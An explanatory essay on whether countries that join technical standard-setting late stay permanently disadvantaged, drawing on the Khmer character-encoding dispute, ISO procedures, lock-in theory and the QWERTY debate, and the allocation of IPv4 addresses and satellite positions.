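# When early exclusion from technical standards becomes permanent for late-joining countries

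## How technical standards are made, and what would count as permanent exclusion

A technical standard is a documented specification, test method or requirement meant for common and repeated use, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the number that represents a letter in a computer file. Organisations called standards bodies write them. One of the best-known international bodies is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, which covers most industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic equipment, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865, covers telecommunications and radio. Most high-income countries have belonged to ISO more or less since it was founded. Membership among low- and middle-income countries jumped only in 1993, according to the World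 Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, and by then many of the standards they would have to use already existed.

A late-joining country is one that began helping to write a standard after others had made the main design choices or handed out whatever the standard allocates. Does the disadvantage of joining late last, or does it fade once the country is taking part? This is somewhat urgent because standards for testing the safety of AI systems are at an early stage, and many countries are again absent.

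The standard for Khmer, Cambodia's own script, is a small example. Unicode and its ISO/IEC counterpart assign a number to every character that computers handle, and the 2000 edition of the ISO/IEC version included a table for Khmer. In May 2001 NiDA, the Cambodian government's information technology authority, objected in its *Letter from Cambodia to JTC 1 Chairman Regarding Khmer Character Encoding* (2001) that nobody had officially consulted the country. NiDA conceded that Cambodia was late and blamed the country's "difficult political situation" in the years when others were developing Unicode.

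The dispute was mostly about subscripts. In Khmer, a consonant that follows another consonant takes a second form, written below the line. Cambodian officials wanted a separate number for each subscript, but the published table had a single control character, *coeng*, which turns the next consonant into its subscript form. In October 2001 the Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers asked for the whole table to be removed (*Cambodian official objection to the existing Khmer block in UCS*, 2001). The responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2/WG 2, met in Singapore that month, with the Cambodians attending as guests. It held that nobody may reassign a position once a character has it, and invited Cambodia to propose additional characters instead (*Resolutions of WG 2 meeting 41*, 2001). The following May Cambodia adopted the table "with regret", explaining that it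 could accept neither more delay nor a national standard incompatible with everyone else's (Cambodian Committee for Standardization of Khmer Characters in Computers, *Revised Cambodian stance regarding Khmer code table in Unicode*, 2002).

### What standards do, and how they come to bind

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes three functions of standards. Measurement standards make results comparable. When India ran its first national survey of living standards in 1950, it found 143 systems of weight in use in the countryside, and it made the metric system compulsory by 1962. Compatibility standards let things made by different people work together. ISO's 1965 container standard, for example, fixed dimensions, stacking rules and twist locks. Quality standards, such as ISO 26262 for the safety of electronic systems in cars, set minimum levels of performance,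 safety or reliability. A single standard can serve several of these functions. An AI evaluation standard is an agreed method for measuring what an AI system can do, how it fails or how safe it is. It starts as a measurement standard and becomes a quality standard when somebody adds a pass mark.

How much a country loses by joining late depends on the standard's function. A country can adapt a quality standard for its home market, as India does with fuel efficiency, though its exporters must still meet whatever foreign buyers demand. Adapting a compatibility standard alone defeats most of the purpose, because the standard's value comes from other people using the same one. Cambodia could have written its own character table in 2002, but text stored that way would have appeared garbled on other people's computers.

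Most standards are formally voluntary. They become binding when buyers write them into contracts, when governments make them a condition of public purchasing, or when a law refers to them. Any of these can bind a country that never agreed to the text. From the 1960s, South Korea gave preference in public purchasing to products that carried its national quality mark. The World Bank points out that the European Union's AI Act will also rely on voluntary standards. World trade rules generally push governments towards international standards.

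### Who decides

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, one per country. A full member chooses which committees to join, either as a participating member, which takes an active part and is expected to vote on drafts, or as an observer, which may comment but need not vote. Experts, many of them from companies, write the drafts, and countries then vote on them. Cheaper classes of membership carry fewer rights, and in 2001 Cambodia was in the lowest class.

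The ITU is a treaty organisation. Companies and universities contribute to its technical work, but only states are full members. Its radio recommendations are generally voluntary, but become binding when the Radio Regulations, a treaty, incorporate them.

Countries have no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the core protocols of the internet. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue for a position. Working groups proceed by "rough consensus", which means broad agreement without unanimity, and they give more weight to working implementations than to paper designs. A late-joining country therefore doesn't have to wait for admission, but it does need people with time to participate. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on IETF work, according to the World Bank.

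In mobile telephony, companies write the specifications through the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). They enter it by joining one of its seven regional or national partner organisations, such as ETSI in Europe or TSDSI in India. A country without a telecoms industry has few companies that could take part.

Some standards never go to a vote. IBM's PC architecture, Microsoft Windows and Adobe's PDF became norms because so many people already used them. *Levelling the Standardization Playing Field in a Globalized Digital Economy* (Srivastava and Mainwaring, 2022) cites a 2010 study that found at least 251 interoperability standards in a laptop. Industry consortia had developed 112 of them, formal standards organisations 90 and individual companies 49. A seat in every formal organisation would therefore have given a government no say in developing the other 64 per cent.

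What it means to join therefore depends on the standards body. Cambodia had to deal with two bodies at once, because the Unicode Consortium, whose leading members are software companies, keeps its character table identical to the ISO/IEC one. Cambodian delegates argued their case in Singapore and then again in San Jose.

### From proposal to publication

ISO is the easiest place to see when a standard's text becomes hard to change. ISO and IEC published their first single rulebook in July 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and it has applied since 5 October. Suppose a national body proposes a new test method in January 2027.

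Before a standard is formally proposed, a committee can keep the idea as a preliminary item for up to 24 months, and in that time a few interested people may settle what the standard will cover. The formal proposal then goes to a 12-week ballot, which the committee's chair may shorten to eight weeks after consulting the proposer and the secretariat, according to the clauses reproduced by the Japanese standards organisations, JISC/JSA (2026). A majority of participating members must approve the proposal, and ISO also asks for at least five of them to support the work actively and nominate experts.

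Those experts form a working group and write the working draft. The content is easiest to change at this stage. An expert with a good argument, or with test data nobody else has, can get a definition changed quickly, and no company has yet built a product to the text. The committee may then circulate a committee draft for comment, sometimes more than once, until its members broadly agree.

Next, every ISO member receives the enquiry draft and has 12 weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 40 countries vote and enough participating members approve, it takes eleven negative votes to stop the draft. Comments can still change the text, sometimes substantially, but a newcomer is now reacting to a structure that others chose. Members then have six weeks to vote on the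 final draft, but the choice is effectively yes or no, and technical objections are held for the next revision.

ISO (2026) now requires projects to reach approval within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months, and cancels those that miss the deadline. The imaginary test method therefore has until about early 2030. Many projects take less time, and the World Bank puts the average for ISO's information technology committees at 2.3 years. A country that first hears of a project when the final draft arrives has missed nearly all the important work. Other bodies use different ballots, but *Standards at a glance*, from the AI Standards Hub, describes six key stages that are broadly common to all of them, beginning with a proposal.

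A standard can still change after publication. ISO has until now polled its members on each standard at regular intervals. From May 2027 each committee will work to "stability dates" and decide for itself whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a document, which probably makes it more important to be on the committee between revisions. How much a revision can undo depends on what people have built on the old text. It can undo almost nothing in a character table, because moving a character corrupts every file that uses it.

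Cambodia was very late on this timeline. Its committee traced the *coeng* design to a meeting report of March 1998. The Cambodian delegation's *Response to WG2 Document N2385* describes the Singapore meeting of October 2001, when the standard was already in print, as the country's "first opportunity to participate".

### A test of permanence

Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: that a country was absent from standard-setting, that it lost out, and that it is still losing out.

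Even Cambodia's absence is less clear than it first looks, since it seems that Cambodian experts were heard but the Cambodian state was not. In *Response to Cambodian official objection to Khmer block (N2380)*, Bauhahn and Everson (2001) defended the table they had helped to design. They described a UNESCO conference in Phnom Penh that many officials attended, and said that a 1997 panel of leading Khmer linguists, under the education ministry, had told them orally that either treatment of subscripts would do. But in April 2002 the president of the Unicode Consortium wrote to the Cambodians, regretting that "insufficient efforts" had gone into consulting them.

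Whether the absence did harm is also disputed. The same letter acknowledged that the *coeng* design conflicts with the way Cambodian schools teach the script, and that some characters in the table were mistakes. But Bauhahn and Everson had real arguments for the design. Researchers kept finding subscripts that nobody had anticipated, and a single control character can handle all of them. Pupils spelling aloud say "coeng" before the name of the letter. Software makers could also reuse code they had already written for Indian scripts.

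As for whether the harm lasts, losses fall into three grades:

- A **permanent disadvantage** outlasts both the country's full formal admission and at least one revision or replacement of the standard, and the country cannot remove it at a cost it could bear.
- A **costly but reversible disadvantage** is one that the country removed, or could remove, at a substantial and identifiable cost.
- A **temporary disadvantage** ends with admission or with the next revision, at little cost to the country.

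The missing Khmer characters were a temporary loss because the standard had room for additions, and the symbols for lunar dates were added soon afterwards. The *coeng* design, however, has remained in every revision since, and the rule that protects it would bind Cambodia as a full voting member just as it did when Cambodia was a guest.

The size of the loss from joining late should be measured against what the same country, with the same income and the same few engineers, would have had if it had joined early. Comparing Cambodia with the United States would not measure this, because the two countries also differ in income and number of engineers.

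The Thai and Korean cases are useful comparisons for Khmer. The Thai table follows an older Thai model even though it departs from Unicode's own principles, as Bauhahn and Everson acknowledge. Korea got its characters re-encoded after publication, through an amendment whose decisive ballot closed in December 1996, according to Whistler (2002), when few programs used the standard yet. Bauhahn and Everson thought the Korean change was a mistake and said that most people agreed. Still, if Cambodia had come forward with a national standard in the mid-1990s, it would quite possibly have got its subscripts.

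Khmer might be a little easier to type today if the subscripts had separate numbers. In *Khmer Encoding Structure*, Hosken (2025) reports that Khmer users still struggle. Typists can store the same visible word in several ways, so searches miss it and spelling checkers reject it. The main cause he identifies is the lack of one agreed order for the signs within a syllable, and separate numbers would have solved at most part of that problem. He also lists the subscripts of *ta* and *da* as easy to confuse, but Cambodia's own proposed table gave those two separate positions as well, so it probably would not have removed the confusion. Cambodia's loss of control over the design looks permanent, but its lateness probably caused a good deal less practical trouble than users now have.

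### Lateness and poverty

A correlation between joining late and doing badly is, on its own, weak evidence that timing matters, because the countries that came late to standards were mostly poor, with small markets and little industry. Each of these disadvantages would have weakened them even if they had attended the first meeting. Srivastava and Mainwaring, who have about 60 years of standards work between them, observe that countries without firms in an industry find it hard to steer its standards, and that some delegations attend meetings for years without proposing anything. Low-income countries take part in 7 per cent of ISO's active technical committees, against 84 per cent for high-income countries, and the low-income share falls as the products become more complex.

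Cambodia is a smaller example of the same problem. The upheaval that delayed its participation also left it with few people to send. When the idea of encoding Khmer first came up, the only part of the government that seemed to deal with international standards bodies was the agriculture ministry, which had no interest in character encoding. Even if Cambodia had been invited earlier, it might have had nobody to respond.

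South Korea shows that a late start need not lead to permanent exclusion. In the 1960s it was rebuilding from war and following standards that others had written, but by the 2010s it was helping to lead work in ISO, IEC and 3GPP. Korea also became rich and built a large electronics industry over those decades, so its record is poor evidence about a country that starts late and stays poor. Income also affects what counts as permanent, because "a cost it could bear" depends on how rich a country is, and the same loss can be permanent for one country but only expensive for another.

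Some evidence can separate the effects of joining late from those of being poor. A rule against moving characters applies whatever a country's income, so Sweden would have met the same refusal in 2001. If a country did badly in one generation of a technology and well in the next while its income barely changed, timing is the likelier explanation. If a poor country sat on the committee from the first meeting and still got nothing it asked for, lateness cannot be the reason.

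## Why an early choice of standard persists, and who loses by it

A rule against moving characters has kept the Khmer table as it was. Most standards have no such rule, and their committees can rewrite them, yet many early choices last for decades. The economist W. Brian Arthur offered one explanation in a model he published in final form in 1989. An early version, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive all at once. Nobody minds which side of the road to drive on, but everyone wants to be on the same side as everyone else, so a side that gets ahead by chance soon has all the traffic, whether or not it is the better side.

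### How a small lead becomes a lasting one

In the model, technologies A and B do the same job. Users arrive one at a time in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each permanently adopts one technology. Half belong to group R, which naturally prefers A, and half to group S, which prefers B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because users can exchange files with more people, or because its makers have had more practice. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

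Suppose that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 0.1 × users of A | 8 + 0.1 × users of B |
| S user | 8 + 0.1 × users of A | 10 + 0.1 × users of B |

If an S user arrives first, it picks B, which is worth 10 to it, over A, which is worth 8. Its preference for B is worth 2 and each extra user of a standard adds 0.1, so once A leads by more than 20 users (2 divided by 0.1), S users pick A as well. R users already prefer A, so from then on every newcomer picks A and B never gains another user. If B gets more than 20 users ahead first, every newcomer picks B instead. Arthur calls this lock-in, and the term now covers any state in which users stay with a standard because each would lose more than it gained by switching.

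Until one technology pulls far enough ahead, A's lead over B rises by one whenever an R user arrives and falls by one whenever an S user does, like the score in a coin-tossing game. With enough users, the lead is certain to cross one threshold or the other. With the figures above, this takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. A and B are equally likely to win at the start, but a lead of 10 gives A about a three-in-four chance of winning.

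Some technologies become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, gets more expensive as people use up the good dam sites. In a market like that, users move towards whichever technology is behind, and in the model each technology's share settles near half, whatever the first few users chose.

Once a market has locked in, a small subsidy for the losing option has no effect. If A leads by 50, an S user gains 3 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 1 for B doesn't change anyone's choice. If A leads by 150, the subsidy would have to exceed 13. Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to work would swing the whole market to B and drive A out instead.

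### What a late arrival loses

If a country with S-type needs arrives when A has 60 users and B has 10, A is worth 14 to it (8 plus 6) and B is worth 11 (10 plus 1). It chooses A voluntarily. But if B had had the 60 users, the country would have got 16, so it loses 2 by arriving late.

Joining is still much better than staying out. A country that built its own B-like system, with no other users, would get 10. As A becomes more popular, the country loses more by staying out, while the gap of 2 between 14 and 16 stays the same. With 600 users on the leading technology, the country would get 68 from A, or 70 if B had led, but only 10 from its own system. Cambodia was in roughly this position when it accepted the Khmer table.

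The whole gap is a loss from lateness only if an earlier arrival would have tipped the market to B. One more S-type country choosing B at the start would have raised B's chance of winning by only about two and a half percentage points, while fifteen choosing it together would have raised that chance from 50 per cent to about 87. So for a small country acting alone, the expected loss from coming late is a small fraction of 2, at least where standards emerge from separate purchases. Committees are different, because one early delegate with a good argument can sometimes settle a design for everybody.

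### Why users who would all gain by moving stay put

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) recounts that Christopher Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to stop the typebars from jamming, and that in 1873 his partner placed the manufacturing rights with Remington. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers had machines with no typebars to jam, and some used a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the home row that could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

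Touch typing then appeared in the late 1880s, and its developers had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. By this time manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new one. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

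In David's explanation, the machine and the skill were useful only together, each became cheaper to rely on as more people had it, and training was hard to undo. The last point matters a good deal for late-joining countries. A standard's installed base is the equipment, software, data and skills that people have already built around it, and the equipment may be the easiest part to replace. In Myanmar, for example, moving to the common text encoding meant dealing with years of existing text.

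Users in Arthur's model never switch, so it can't explain why people who are able to switch don't. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains this by the disadvantage of moving first. If 61 S users are all on A, each has 60 others to exchange with and gets 14. If they all moved to B, each would get 16. But the first to move would have nobody to exchange with and would get only 10, and anyone who moved before 20 others had would be worse off until more followed. Everybody would therefore rather move late, and it may well be that nobody moves at all. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

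They also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which newcomers switch to a new standard too readily because they ignore the harm to people left behind on the old one. A poor country that has just finished paying for the old equipment could easily be among them.

Users can avoid this outcome. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists three alternatives to everyone choosing separately: negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. In the worked example, a converter that passed on half the value of A's 60 users would give the country 14 from B (10, plus 1 for B's own users, plus 3 through the converter), the same as it gets from A, and a better converter would make B the better choice.

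### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David wrote that QWERTY had persisted even though it was "the wrong system" for the industry to have standardised on. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which re-examined the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. According to JLW Newsletter's *History & Technology*, Dvorak himself conducted the Navy's 1944 study, which is a good reason to discount it. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was close to the best available answer to the problem its designers faced in 1873, though that problem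 soon went away. On this evidence, QWERTY is an example of a choice that outlasted its reason without doing much harm.

Their broader objection is that people use "path dependence", the idea that early events steer later outcomes, for three quite different situations. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) they separate these by degree:

- **First-degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm, because the alternatives were no better.
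- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than another, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree:** a better outcome was known and achievable at a cost worth paying, and people still failed to reach it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because somebody has to know enough to see the better choice and yet fail to make money by organising it. They point out that the users in Arthur's model seem to know what they would get today but nothing about later. Users who could see that B would be better once enough people had it might choose B from the start, or wait.

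Liebowitz and Margolis's history of home video helps test how much an early lead matters. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA started selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Its larger cassette held more tape, so it could record for longer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, still lists VHS as an inferior technology that the market locked in, but Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the latecomer won because buyers preferred it. A two-year lead in a young market is a weak test, because few people had yet built up a library of tapes.

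Some laboratory evidence also supports their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 article by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran experimental markets and found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. However, participants in a laboratory market don't have ten years' practice with one product, as a typist might.

In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David replies that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. History can decide an outcome without making it a bad one, so the theory holds even if QWERTY is a good keyboard. This seems right, although it is a more modest claim than the one he made in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis have also limited their claim. Their 1998 encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, says that stories of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets,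 but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Standards committees, treaties and governments' purchasing rules are largely nonmarket contexts.

### Efficient for everyone, or only on average

The dispute over QWERTY is slightly beside the point for a late-joining country, because Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether an early choice makes the world as a whole poorer, not whether it makes one country poorer. Suppose that R users outnumber S users three to one. Having everyone on A is then better in total than having everyone on B, and no market has failed, but each S user still gets 2 less than if everyone were on B. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a loss as an error if fixing it would cost more than the loss itself, but it may still be a permanent disadvantage for the country that bears it.

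The remedy they favour can make matters worse for latecomers. They argue that the owner of a better technology, such as a patent holder, will subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. In an example with 100 eventual users, the owner of the better option could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, against 1,450 for the owner of the worse one, so the better option can win even if it starts behind. But the later users who repay the subsidy may well be late-joining countries. In the worked example, an owner of A could charge the S-type country almost 3 and it would still join, because its next best option is worth only 11. Its loss, compared with a world in which B had led and was free to use, would then be nearly 5 instead of 2.

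Ernst, Lee and Kwak (2014), in *Standards, innovation, and latecomer economic development*, describe how latecomer firms that have not contributed the core technology behind international standards have to accept the standards and pay the royalties that dominant companies set. Ernst and colleagues think latecomer countries should judge standards work largely by what their people learn from it, and they don't conclude that these firms should stay away.

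An outcome is on the "Pareto frontier" if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. With many R users and many S users, everyone on A and everyone on B are both on the frontier, and the two groups disagree about which to choose. In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991) looks at broadcasting, radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing, and finds that disputes between states were mostly of this kind. Better information would not have ended them, since nobody was mistaken about what they wanted. The outcomes depended on the states' interests and relative power.

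Satellite positions, one of Krasner's examples, show how his view differs from Arthur's. If power decides the outcome, an early arrangement lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, and a late country with something to withhold can get it changed. But the theory is a little too easy to confirm, because whoever wins can look powerful afterwards. A fair test has to identify a country's leverage before the result is known.

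According to Mattli and Büthe's *Setting International Standards* (2003), countries mostly wrote their own standards until the 1980s, with little regard for anyone else's. When international standards became important, some countries' domestic arrangements fitted the international bodies much better than others'. Where a national standards body already gathers firms' views and settles a common position, the country's experts can arrive early with a draft based on what their own firms do. Mattli and Büthe treat this as a first-mover advantage, because those firms then have little to change while firms elsewhere pay to switch.

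Büthe and Mattli surveyed businesses in several countries and industries for *The New Global Rulers*. They concluded that influence in ISO and IEC, which account for 85 per cent of international product standards, comes from supplying information in time and speaking with a single voice, and does not simply follow economic power. On this view, even a country that has belonged to ISO since 1947 can be a few months late to project after project, so joining earlier would not solve the problem. The theory probably applies less well to industry consortia, where companies don't need a national position. Wealth also still helps, because good national institutions are easier to build in a rich country.

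### What to look for in the history

These accounts predict different outcomes for a late-joining country, and historical evidence could count against each of them.

| Account | What a late-joining country should experience | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur and David | The early choice survives the country's admission, and becomes harder to change as users, data and skills build up. A new generation of technology gives it a fresh chance. | Latecomers cheaply overturn standards that others have built a great deal on. |
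| Farrell and Saloner | Users stay on a standard that they would all like to leave, until somebody coordinates the move or pays the first to go. | Users move one by one, with no coordination or help. |
| Liebowitz and Margolis | Harmful choices give way once somebody can profit from replacing them. Those that remain cost more to fix than they are worth. | A known and affordable improvement goes unmade for many years. |
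| Krasner | The terms improve when the country gains leverage, however late it joined. | Countries with no leverage win large concessions, or countries with plenty win none. |
| Mattli and Büthe | A country gains influence once its national body is well organised and quick, even if it is still fairly poor. | Well-organised latecomers remain without influence. |

The three accounts differ most in what they predict when a new generation of a technology begins. Nobody has built anything on the new standard yet, so Arthur would expect a country that did badly last time to be able to compete again. Krasner would expect improvement only if the country had become more powerful, and Mattli and Büthe only if it had developed the necessary institutions at home. Rich latecomers don't help much in telling these accounts apart, because they usually have both the power and the institutions. Countries that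 stayed poor but had either a strong bargaining position or a capable national standards body are more informative.

Arthur's model of increasing returns also leaves out scarcity. In the model, each early user makes the technology more valuable to the next one. But when a standard comes with a limited supply of resources, such as numbers or places in orbit, each early user leaves less for the next. A latecomer may then be unable to use a standard that suits it well because the supply has run out.

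## Internet addresses and satellite positions given out first come, first served

Every device that sends data over the internet needs a numerical address to receive replies. In IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that became the worldwide standard, an address is 32 binary digits long, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. That was slightly fewer than the number of people in the world when engineers published the specification in 1981, but the network had only a few hundred computers then, so the supply must have looked ample.

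Communications satellites have a similar problem. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground and a dish can stay pointed at it. Satellites in this geostationary orbit interfere with one another if they use the same frequencies and are too close together, which limits how many the orbit can hold.

Internet addresses and satellite positions went largely to whoever asked first. Developing countries then won a reserved satellite position for each member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but they never won a reserve of addresses.

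### How the addresses ran out

In the early internet, an organisation could only get a block of 256, 65,536 or about 16.8 million addresses. A university with 2,000 computers needed more than 256, so it typically got 65,536. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, writes in his January 2026 review that these early allocations "could be extravagant". The United States Department of Defense had at least seven of the largest blocks, which together hold about 117 million addresses, nearly three times as many as India has now. Until 2021 nobody announced these blocks to the rest of the internet, so they carried no public traffic.

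Regional registries began taking over the allocation of internet addresses in the early 1990s, and they asked applicants to show that they needed the addresses. Africa was the last region to get its own registry. African engineers met in Cotonou, Benin, in 1998 to plan one, but AFRINIC received formal accreditation only in 2005 (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, *AfriNIC*, 2026). Until then, African networks depended on registries elsewhere.

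The central pool that supplied the registries ran out in early 2011, and by the end of 2021 the registries had more or less exhausted their own stocks. Networks that want more than a handful of addresses now usually buy or lease them from somebody else. Huston's review gives the resulting distribution:

| | IPv4 addresses (millions) | Share of world total | Addresses per person |
|---|---|---|---|
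| United States | 1,610 | 43.7% | 4.67 |
| South Korea | 112 | 3.1% | 2.18 |
| Japan | 189 | 5.1% | 1.55 |
| South Africa | 27 | 0.7% | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 80 | 2.2% | 0.36 |
| China | 343 | 9.3% | 0.24 |
| India | 42 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| World | 3,687 | 100% | 0.45 |

These figures are based on where the holder has its offices, which isn't always where people use the addresses. The Seychelles, for instance, has 68.5 addresses per resident, presumably because address brokers find it a convenient place to register.

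AFRINIC started late but still had addresses to give out after the central pool ran out. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of allocated addresses in its region grew by about 72 million, compared with 35 million in the Asia-Pacific region, which has roughly three times as many people. AFRINIC then rationed what remained. Since January 2020, a network can get at most 1,024 addresses at a time and must show that it is using 90 per cent of what it already has before asking for more, according to APNIC's *Analysis of AFRINIC's IPv4 Soft Landing policy* (2023). In 2021 and 2022, 50 of the 56 economies that AFRINIC serves received at least one block. At the end of 2025, it still had about 774,000 addresses available, while the European and North American registries had almost none.

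### Whether allocation by need was fair

There are good arguments for allocating addresses by need. Registries charged fees but set no price on the addresses themselves, and an operator in Lagos faced much the same test as one in London. If the registries had reserved addresses for countries with hardly any networks, those addresses would have sat unused while operators elsewhere went without. Each region also developed its own rules, so African networks had a say in how to ration Africa's addresses. The IETF also foresaw the shortage. Its study around 1992 concluded that 32-bit addresses would not be enough, and its remedy was a new protocol with much longer addresses. If everyone had moved to it promptly, there would have been little need for rationing.

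A country could show a need for addresses only once it had computers, and in 1990 India had few to list. Mobile internet use grew fastest between 2014 and 2016, several years after the central pool ran out. The needs test also did little about addresses already held, so early recipients could keep those they no longer needed, and registries later let them sell them. Huston calls this pattern "an evident early adopter reward". At the average price in early 2026, the Department of Defense's seven blocks would be worth about $2.6 billion.

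Both arguments are sound, because a needs test can be fair among people who apply in the same year and still be unfair to people who apply twenty years later. India's late demand for addresses hurt it much more than its late arrival at the standards body. An Indian engineer at the meetings where the protocol was designed could not have got India more addresses under a needs test, because the country would still have had few computers. She could have changed the outcome only by persuading the others to make the addresses longer or to set some aside.

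### What it would cost India to catch up

India has about 1.46 billion people and 42 million addresses. To reach the world average of 0.45 addresses per person, it would need about 657 million, or about 615 million more than it has. The average sale price in the weeks up to 10 January 2026 was about $22 an address. At that price the additional addresses would cost $13.5 billion, or a little over $9 for each Indian.

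But nobody could buy them all at that price, because far too few are for sale. About 33.4 million addresses changed hands worldwide in 2025. If India bought that many every year, it would need more than 18 years to reach the average. The world's networks hold roughly 580 million addresses that they don't announce to the public internet, but even all of those would not quite fill the gap. An order on this scale would also push up the price, so $13.5 billion is a lower bound.

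Indian operators show no sign of trying to reach the world average by buying addresses. In 2025, purchases and other transfers brought about 105,000 more addresses into India than left it. Brazil, which is also below the average, transferred out about 3 million more than it took in, and its largest foreign buyer was the United States. A poor seller may simply need the money, but if a shortage of addresses were seriously limiting Brazilian networks, one would expect them to outbid American networks at least some of the time.

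Prices support this. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. The average price fell by half during 2025, and in January 2026 one large block sold for $9 an address. Huston attributes the fall to the big cloud companies, above all Amazon, which had bought what they expected to need and left the market. An Indian operator trying to catch up in 2021 would have paid more than twice what it would pay now, so being late had some advantage in this case.

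### How 35 people share an address

India manages with so few addresses because its networks share them. A phone on a mobile network usually has a private address that works only inside that network. When the phone opens a web page, a device called a network address translator replaces the private address with a public one, adds a port number, and records which phone the port number belongs to. The web server replies to that public address and port, and the translator uses its record to pass the reply to the right phone.

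Each address has 65,536 port numbers. India has about 35 people per address, so if every Indian were online at once and all of the country's addresses were available for sharing, each person would have almost 1,900 ports, far more than a phone normally needs. In practice, servers and businesses take up many of the addresses, but the translator can also reuse a port for connections to different places. Worldwide, about 30 billion devices share about 3 billion announced addresses this way.

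Sharing an address causes problems for both users and operators. Nobody outside can start a connection to the phone, because the translator has no record of where to send it. Users therefore can't easily run a server at home, and a video call between two of them may have to go through a third computer. A website that blocks an address because of one person's abuse also blocks everyone else who shares it. Operators have to buy translators, expand them as traffic grows, and often keep records so that they can tell the police who was using a given port. Huston reports that some operators have concluded they can't afford to keep sharing addresses, while many others still think it is cheaper than changing.

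Rich countries bear much of this burden too, since most American homes also sit behind a translator. Sitting behind one also makes a device harder to attack, because strangers can't reach it. The disadvantage specific to latecomers is probably in running services rather than using them, because a hosting company needs public addresses that customers can connect to. Amazon alone announced about 157 million at the end of 2025, nearly four times India's stock. A new hosting company that wanted 1,024 would pay about $22,500 at the average price, and probably somewhat more, because small blocks tend to cost more per address. A business with investors can afford that, but a university that went online in 1988 never had to pay it.

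African companies also have barely any local market to buy addresses from. AFRINIC's region recorded two of the world's 5,619 transfers in 2025. The registry has also been in crisis. Cloud Innovation, an address broker registered in the Seychelles, sued it repeatedly after a dispute about misuse of addresses, and courts in Mauritius, where AFRINIC has its headquarters, froze its bank accounts and blocked its elections. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, AFRINIC had to work without a board from 2022. Scarcity contributed to the crisis by making addresses valuable enough to fight over. AFRINIC's legal position also mattered, because it is an ordinary company under Mauritian law and has no international immunity.

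### A replacement with enough for everyone

IPv6, the protocol that came out of the IETF's work in the 1990s, uses 128-bit addresses, and countries' shares of them are also very unequal. Registries often count IPv6 space in blocks large enough for one site, such as an office or a home. The United States has about 27 of these blocks per person, while India has 0.3. But India still has plenty of addresses, because a single block contains 2^80 of them, vastly more than the whole of IPv4. Networks have so far announced only 0.0037 per cent of the possible blocks.

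A device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with a server that has only an IPv4 address. Network operators that adopt IPv6 therefore have to pay to run both protocols or translate between them until nearly everyone else has switched. This is close to the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

Countries with few IPv4 addresses have had more reason to move to IPv6 early, and some have. In 2017 the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio's use of IPv6 prompted its main rivals to follow, which drove much of that year's worldwide growth in IPv6 use. In China the share of users with IPv6 rose from 32 per cent at the start of 2024 to 54 per cent at the end of 2025. By then operators had announced 84 per cent of India's IPv6 space, 89 per cent of South Africa's and almost all of Egypt's. In South Korea, which has more than two IPv4 addresses per person, operators had announced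 under 1 per cent.

The announced share is a rough guide because it measures address space, not users, and one large allocation can distort it. Much of the United States' unannounced space is probably a huge block that the bank Capital One obtained in 2023. The share also provides little information about smaller African countries. AFRINIC made only 133 of the 3,645 IPv6 allocations worldwide in 2025, though Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people.

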